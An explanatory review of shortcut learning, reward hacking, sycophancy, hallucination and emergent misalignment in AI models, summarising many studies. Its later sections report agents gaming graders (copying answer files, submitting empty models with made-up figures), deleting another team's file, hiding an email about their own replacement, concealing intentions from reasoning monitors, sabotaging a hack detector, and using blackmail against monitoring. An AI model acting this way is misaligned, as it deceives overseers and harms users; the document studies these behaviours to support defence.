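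Explanation methods also disagree with each other. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted shortcuts of increasing strength and measured whether each method gave less importance to the real concepts as networks stopped using them. The paper's own method did so on both datasets, but none of three variants of a competing method did consistently. A dishonest developer can also manipulate the explanation. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race but looked harmless when examined with LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods. Both methods query a classifier with artificially altered inputs, and these classifiers detected such inputs and applied a harmless rule to them.

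Some evidence does suggest that explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods can detect them, judging by how much their explanations differ between networks with and without a shortcut. But a user with a single network has no shortcut-free network to compare it with. Bolaños and colleagues had more practical success. They extracted the parts of each audio clip that most influenced the classifier, had six audio models describe them, and kept descriptions that at least three models agreed on. The descriptions revealed three of the four shortcuts their classifiers had learned, including laughter as a cue for applause. For the fourth, wind, the method produced only "continuous sound". Explanations seem good enough to suggest cues, but a claim that a network relies on one should be based on changing the cue and observing the output.

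### Correcting the network

Once the cue is known, designers can balance the data by collecting more counterexamples or discarding other examples. Discarding can be very wasteful. Cutting every group in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest would leave only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the data and changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group DRO, as Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, explain, minimises the loss of the worst group:

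min_θ max_g L(θ, g)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L(θ, g) is the average loss on group g. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.05 on the 98% of examples that fit the shortcut and 2.0 on the other 2%, while another has a loss of 0.15 on both. The first is better under ordinary training because its average loss is lower, 0.089 against 0.15. The second is better under group DRO because its worst group loss is 0.15 instead of 2.0. In practice, the method multiplies each group's loss by a weight, which it raises for groups with high losses.

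This does little if the network can memorise the small groups, because then every group's training loss is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights, neither of which had helped under ordinary training.

Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned the intended feature but gives the shortcut too much weight in its final layer. Designers freeze the rest of the network and retrain that layer on a small set with groups of equal size, preferably of images the network has not already fitted. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had confirmed to form such groups automatically for a toxic-comment classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work with human labels. But on MNLI, the same method reduced BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making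 it more robust.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as hospitals. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. If a scanner's noise predicts disease strongly in one hospital and weakly in another, the best classifier would weight the noise differently in each, so the method should discard it. If the link is equally strong in both, the data provide no basis for discarding it.

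| Method | What it changes | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The training examples | Group labels |
| Group DRO | The objective | Group labels for all training and validation examples |
| Last-layer retraining | The final layer | Group labels for a small balanced set |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The features the network extracts | The environment of each example, and environments in which the shortcut's strength differs |

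### Choosing among corrected networks

Delzer and Bender tested correction under conditions a small medical project might face. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. They applied five correction methods to the same flawed ResNet-18 networks, including group DRO and last-layer retraining. Two of the other methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

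The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It edits images until the network changes its answer, then shows the edited images to a teacher. If the teacher judges that the right answer has not changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies for three of the nine dataset versions. In Squares, the network should judge the brightness of a small square and ignore the background. In Smiling, the shortcut is a watermark. Follicles consists of microscope images of ovarian follicles. Its shortcut is size, which the researchers did not plant. The number before each slash comes from true group labels, and the number after it comes from labels made with SpRAy.

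| Method | Squares | Smiling | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1 / 52.1 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 82.7 / 76.1 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 / 64.2 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 79.2 / 73.5 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 / 76.1 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 76.6 / 78.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 / 86.8 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.8 / 68.8 |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 94.5 | 79.6 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions, but this ranking needs caution because Bender helped to devise CFKD, and its teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining also had to reuse images the networks had mostly memorised. CFKD failed on one version of a tumour dataset, where the average stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, partly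 because judging edited tissue images takes expert knowledge.

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect only for Squares. Of 30 unsmiling faces that it placed in the group with an opaque watermark, only six belonged there. For four of the nine versions, it produced no usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have gotten the same results.

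Bad labels also affect the choice of the final network. Correction methods have settings to tune, and designers normally try many and keep the network that does best on the validation images. If only two of those images come from a rare group, doing well on that group is largely a matter of chance. A network that is right on half of such images has a one in four chance of getting both right. Among 20 such networks with independent chances, at least one would almost certainly get both right.

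On Follicles, RR-ClArC's validation results with true labels still led to a good choice. With SpRAy's labels, the validation results had no meaningful relationship to the test results, and Delzer and Bender compare the choice to picking a network at random. The chosen network averaged 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Follicles had more than two validation images in each group, so bad labels are a more likely cause there than the shortage of images. On Smiling, one of the 20 candidates with the best validation results would have done about as well as the best network with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to a worse choice.

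### Cues that nobody proposes

Each of these searches depends on someone or something proposing the cue. G-AUDIT needs a recorded attribute, a matched pair needs a chosen property to change, and UNMASK needs a pattern that a language model can think of and express as code. A writing style or a topic may be impossible to express in code. In the toxic comments, UNMASK found terms for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female".

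Clustering can reveal cues that nobody suspected. In Delzer and Bender's tests, the clustering method SpRAy grouped tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and it grouped faces by background colour when the researchers were looking for gender. But these unexpected cues also kept SpRAy from separating the images by the cue the researchers wanted to correct, and a person still had to recognise what the images in each cluster had in common.

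Sakib and colleagues tried to correct a model without identifying the cue. Their method measures which answer the model favours at successive layers. If that preference grows, the method strengthens it. If an early preference for "yes" fails to grow, the method counteracts it. Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone. This corrected 17.7% of the errors but made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed when the gender word changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, so much of the reliance on gender remained.

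An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery stages of UNMASK to data for testing reward models, which score language models' answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significantly linked to the preferred answer. They could not tell whether the data contained no such cue or contained one that their code could not express.

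## What goes wrong when the objective is not what was meant?

A network that relies on a shortcut gets the right answers in training for the wrong reason. The training labels are correct, and enough examples where the shortcut fails could teach it the intended rule. In a specification gap, the score itself rewards something the designers don't want. For example, if a programming agent is rewarded whenever all the tests pass, it gets the same reward for editing the tests as for fixing the program. More examples scored in the same way would not help, because they would reward the same behaviour.

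### Proxies and Goodhart's law

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective from the proxy. The true objective r*(x, y) is how good a response y to a request x is by the designers' standards. Nobody can compute it, so training uses a proxy r̃(x, y), built from human ratings, another model's ratings or an automatic check. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks responses differently from the true objective.

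All three kinds of proxy lose information. A model of human preferences compresses accuracy, tone and safety into one number. An AI judge's scores reflect its blind spots. An automatic check of a final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues propose that reward hacking in general results from the combination of this compression, strong optimisation, and models and evaluators adapting to each other. The proposal organises the findings well, but it is so broad that it's hard to think of a result that would contradict it.

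In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Harder optimisation makes the problem worse, even when the flaw in the measure stays the same. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score from the evaluator, and that a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If it generates 10, the chance that they include such a worthless response is about 1%. With 1,000 responses the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

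In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in reward models. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against a smaller one, the proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When they picked the best of n responses, the change in the large model's score followed

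R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the responses have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies trained on more judgements held up better. A penalty for moving away from the original model, the usual safeguard, worked much like stopping earlier. The "true" score here came from another reward model, so the experiment shows the shape of the effect but not how soon real people would notice the decline.

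### Sycophancy

People tend to like responses that agree with them, so a proxy built from their ratings rewards agreement. The result is sycophancy, in which a model gives users the answer they seem to want at the expense of accuracy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found it in five AI assistants. They also analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views.

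In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion.

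Sycophancy remains a problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026. Sycophancy accounts for 9.1% of the 3,607 complaints about AI agents in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. The complaints are unverified public posts sorted by a language model, so they show what users complain about and not how often it happens.

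### Reasoning models in eight settings

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call it specification gaming and test for it in eight settings, five of which involve no programming.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
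| Customer service | Withholding a rating link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a replacement assistant |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming (easy and hard problems, counted separately) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
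| Multiple choice with the scoring revealed | Choosing a wrong answer because the grader favours it |
| Multiple choice with a rewarded action | Choosing an action people would not want because it earns a high reward |

As a control, in half of the runs in the email setting, the colleague's email recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant, which does not threaten the model's own position. The measure is how much more often the model hides the email about itself than the one about the Slack assistant.

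Every frontier model the researchers tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Some of the settings are open to dispute, because a programmer who matches a faulty test might reasonably believe that the test defines what the customer wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that some settings may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of them at least one model rarely gamed the task, so the intended behaviour can't have been too hard to recognise.

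To find a cause, they compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to produce the second. The second model gamed the tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which fits with the heavy use of programming problems in this kind of training. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the first models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

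Giving a model more room to reason had a smaller and less consistent effect. All six models in this comparison cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model did better with more effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

### Agents that work through longer tasks

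*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that could run commands and edit files. The tasks fall into four families (data pipelines, searches of system logs, performance tuning and file reconstruction), with six steps in each. An honest solution was always available, and the instructions did not mention cheating or evaluation.

In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log file, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them out in two calls. That file existed only because the task was being graded, so the method would fail on a real log. A user might still not object, because the answers were right and nothing in the task forbade copying them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a predictive model. It read the program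 that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with made-up accuracy figures.

The table gives the share of runs with at least one exploit. The hard versions take more work to solve honestly because they have larger datasets, tighter limits and more decoys, but they offer the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Task success (%) | Exploits, standard (%) | Exploits, hard (%) |
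|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
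| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Each model had at most a few hundred scored runs, so a rate of 0.6% is only one or two episodes, and the order of the models near the top means little. The rate rose from the standard to the hard versions in all 13 models. A successful honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive when they are simpler than the honest route. A model that never cheats on easy tasks may therefore still cheat on difficult ones.

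Exploits also became more common when the agent had to complete several steps in a row, and they rose sharply at five steps. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't confirm its work before submitting it.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their design and pre-training. V3 then learned mainly from example responses, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than twenty times as high. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found an increase, but of only 56%, between V3 and R1, a related model that had other training besides reinforcement learning. The size of the increase therefore depends on the tasks and on the rest of the training. Other companies' models provide weaker evidence that reinforcement learning raises the exploit rate. For example, the Anthropic comparison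 is between the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also went through reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate of zero on the standard tasks suggests that developers can largely prevent exploits.

### Rates in newer models

All of these models are at least a year old. The newest results vary even more widely. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

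The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the differences among the best models are uncertain, but the gap between 4% and 50% is clear. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating rates from different tests are not comparable, because each test offers different opportunities to cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most did not admit it when asked.

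Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without the cheated passes, the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%.

### Confident fabrication

Language models often state false things with confidence. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, uses this example and argues that the behaviour persists because the usual grading rewards it.

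Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing raises its expected score even when p is small. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who train or select models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

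Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and should abstain.

Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but with 1 point for each right answer and 3 points off for each error, it would score −201 per 100 questions, compared with −56 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Neither model was told about a penalty,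 but under this rule both would have done better by never answering, which scores 0.

Grading explains why fabrication persists better than it explains how fabrication begins. Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pre-training, where a model learns to produce plausible text. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

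Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected in 2025 that the remedy would not suit the market, because users might abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer and because estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. This objection is consistent with the diagnosis, since if users prefer a confident guess, their satisfaction is one more proxy that rewards fabrication. The threshold also works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, and the rule fits short questions better than long answers, which can mix true and false statements.

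Later work tested the idea in training and in grading. *TruthRL*, by Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025), rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and treated abstentions as neutral. It reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning across four sets of factual questions, which suggests that changing the reward changes the behaviour. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark of 6,000 questions that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. The best model at its launch scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only two others scored above zero, so most models of the time answered too freely to gain points under this scoring.

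### A penalty on the wrong target

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, usually presenting the exploit as a sensible way to save time. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for such reasoning in 2025, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

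Google later did something similar by accident, applying a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

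If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, far less than the drop in vocabulary suggests. This calculation is rough because it combines different measures. Still, anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought hacking was falling steeply when it was probably increasing.

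In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which reinforcement learning can produce even when the reasoning isn't mistakenly penalized.

### Better instructions, hidden tests and human review

Telling a model not to cheat helps, though not always. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the specific exploit in each setting and told the models to avoid it. This lowered the overall cheating rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the programming exploits declined much less. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing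 the test's infrastructure. Cheating rose in four models, but some of those increases may be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions.

Such instructions work best against exploits their writer has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants detectable exploits in programming tasks, including some that the instructions do not cover. Planting the exploits also makes detection automatic, which matters because human inspectors and AI judges can miss a hack.

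A specification can also give the model an honest alternative to making up an answer. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, fabrication fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it was 7%. The same approach worked less well on the programming problems. Permission to skip a task, like credit for answering "I don't know", removes the reason to invent an answer only if the model detects that it can't do the task.

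Changing the environment had a larger effect in Thaman's tests. The hardened version restricted file access, protected the grading code, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading code and restricting file access helped most. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models get better at finding subtler flaws.

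Hidden tests prevent an agent from tailoring its work to the checks it can see. They caught the made-up accuracy figures in the data pipeline, which had passed every visible check. But they mainly detect cheating and don't necessarily deter it, since exploits became more common at exactly the steps with hidden checks. They are also still proxies, and they become targets if a developer keeps training until the agent passes them.

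The same is true of human review. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to check a model's answers under time limits, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. After the training, reviewers accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, although the model had not improved at either. If people review a sample of work that is not used in training, the model has less opportunity to learn what convinces them.

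Catching a cheat may also fail to deter other agents that have already seen it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models working in teams. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating learned from teammates or in training can also carry over to other tasks and other kinds of misconduct.

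## How does behaviour arise that nobody planned?

Training a system on one task can change what it does on others, because it uses the same weights for all of them. An agent may learn a goal that fits every training task but leads to unintended behaviour in new conditions. A language model that learns one bad habit may pick up others that were not in its training data.

### The coin at the end of the level

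In 2022 a team led by Lauro Langosco trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still clearing the obstacles, because they had learned to go right. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills under a distribution shift but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

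There was no specification gap in this case, because the agents earned points for reaching the coin and would have earned none for running past it. But going right led to the coin in every training level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Going right was a shortcut, and counterexamples reduced the agents' reliance on it, as they do with shortcuts in classifiers. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it.

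In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history determines which goal it learns. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents each trained on one goal, and copies of them then trained on a second, which gave 108 agents in all. The researchers tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

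Training hadn't specified how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the agents' choices were orderly. For each agent, a single score per object predicted which object it chose more often in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Values learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second goal didn't share the valued feature.

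Brown and Young explain these patterns by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 2 and the cross shape a value of 2. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it next adds only 1 to black and 1 to the cross shape. The agent ends with red still at 2, the cross shape at 3 and black at 1. Black would have reached 2 if the agent had trained only on the black cross, but the value already learned for the cross shape left less for black to gain. In this simplified example, the agent would prefer the red cross, worth 5, to the black cross it trained on last, worth 4.

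In the full model, some features can count for more than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The agents were small networks in a toy world, each trained with one random seed. Language models also go through several stages of training, but nobody knows whether their habits combine this simply.

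### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, for example, and offered dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

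*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the lack of an innocent reason for writing the code seems to have mattered.

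Bad advice can cause the effect as well as code. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced it with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). After being fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

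Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example of bad behaviour. The OpenAI researchers therefore infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some internal representation of it.

### The persona explanation

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. Pre-training text comes from many kinds of people, and a model needs to represent how they differ to predict what they write. If a malicious author is ten times as likely as a helpful one to supply insecure code without a warning, three such examples multiply the odds that the author is malicious by 1,000. If the user asked for insecure code, both authors would supply it, and the odds would not change. Gradient descent does not literally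 perform this calculation, but it illustrates why a broad change of character could fit thousands of narrow examples, and why having the user ask for insecure code could prevent that change.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into a small number of active features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested what each one did. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad advice during training also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

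In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a subspace (a set of directions in the model's internal activity) during training. The subspace was already present before fine-tuning, and removing it cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the original subspace to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked learning of that behaviour as well as its spread, rather than the spread alone. All the measurements came from one model with 14 billion weights.

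A change of character may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could both move towards a worse character and become less able to play others.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Emergent misalignment can persist after it appears to have been removed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed it in their tests. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that several apparent fixes can leave the behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

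The researchers tried mixing harmful data with harmless data, adding harmless data afterwards, and giving an innocent reason for the harmful answers. In one dataset, recipes were poisonous only if they contained fish. Other datasets used Betley's insecure code as the harmful examples. The table compares misalignment rates for ordinary questions and for questions with a cue from the training data. The fish row covers one question, and the other rows are averages over eight questions.

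| Model and training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | "Fishing trip" in place of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
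| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Request for class materials | near 0% | 7.1% |

These models had learned a correlation between a harmless feature of the prompt and bad behaviour, much as an image classifier can learn to rely on the background. Ordinary test questions don't contain the feature, so the models pass. The fourth row is more reassuring than the others, since later training on harmless chats left only a small effect. The last row shows that an innocent reason for writing insecure code did not completely prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1, which qualifies the result of the original control experiment. In GPT-4o, the rate with the same cue was only 0.3%.

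Real training data would usually contain a few harmful examples scattered among many harmless ones, whether they got in by accident or through deliberate poisoning. A developer would then have to guess the cue to find the problem.

### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Researchers supplied the insecure code deliberately to see what effect it would have. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking, which ordinary training can produce unintentionally, could have a similar effect. They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. When the model began to cheat, other misconduct also increased, although training did not reward it. When the model was asked to work on a program for detecting reward hacking,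 it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of runs.

The team found three measures that helped. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was safety training on varied tasks. Safety training on ordinary chats alone made the model behave well in chats, but misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable. This cut the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks. According to the persona explanation, this works because cheating is no longer a sign of bad character when it is allowed.

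Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that only cheating could earn the reward. They measured misconduct in simulated conversations and in two workplace scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a human colleague so that the company would expand the model's role. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. Models trained with inoculation prompting also cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes in the tasks also kept misconduct low.

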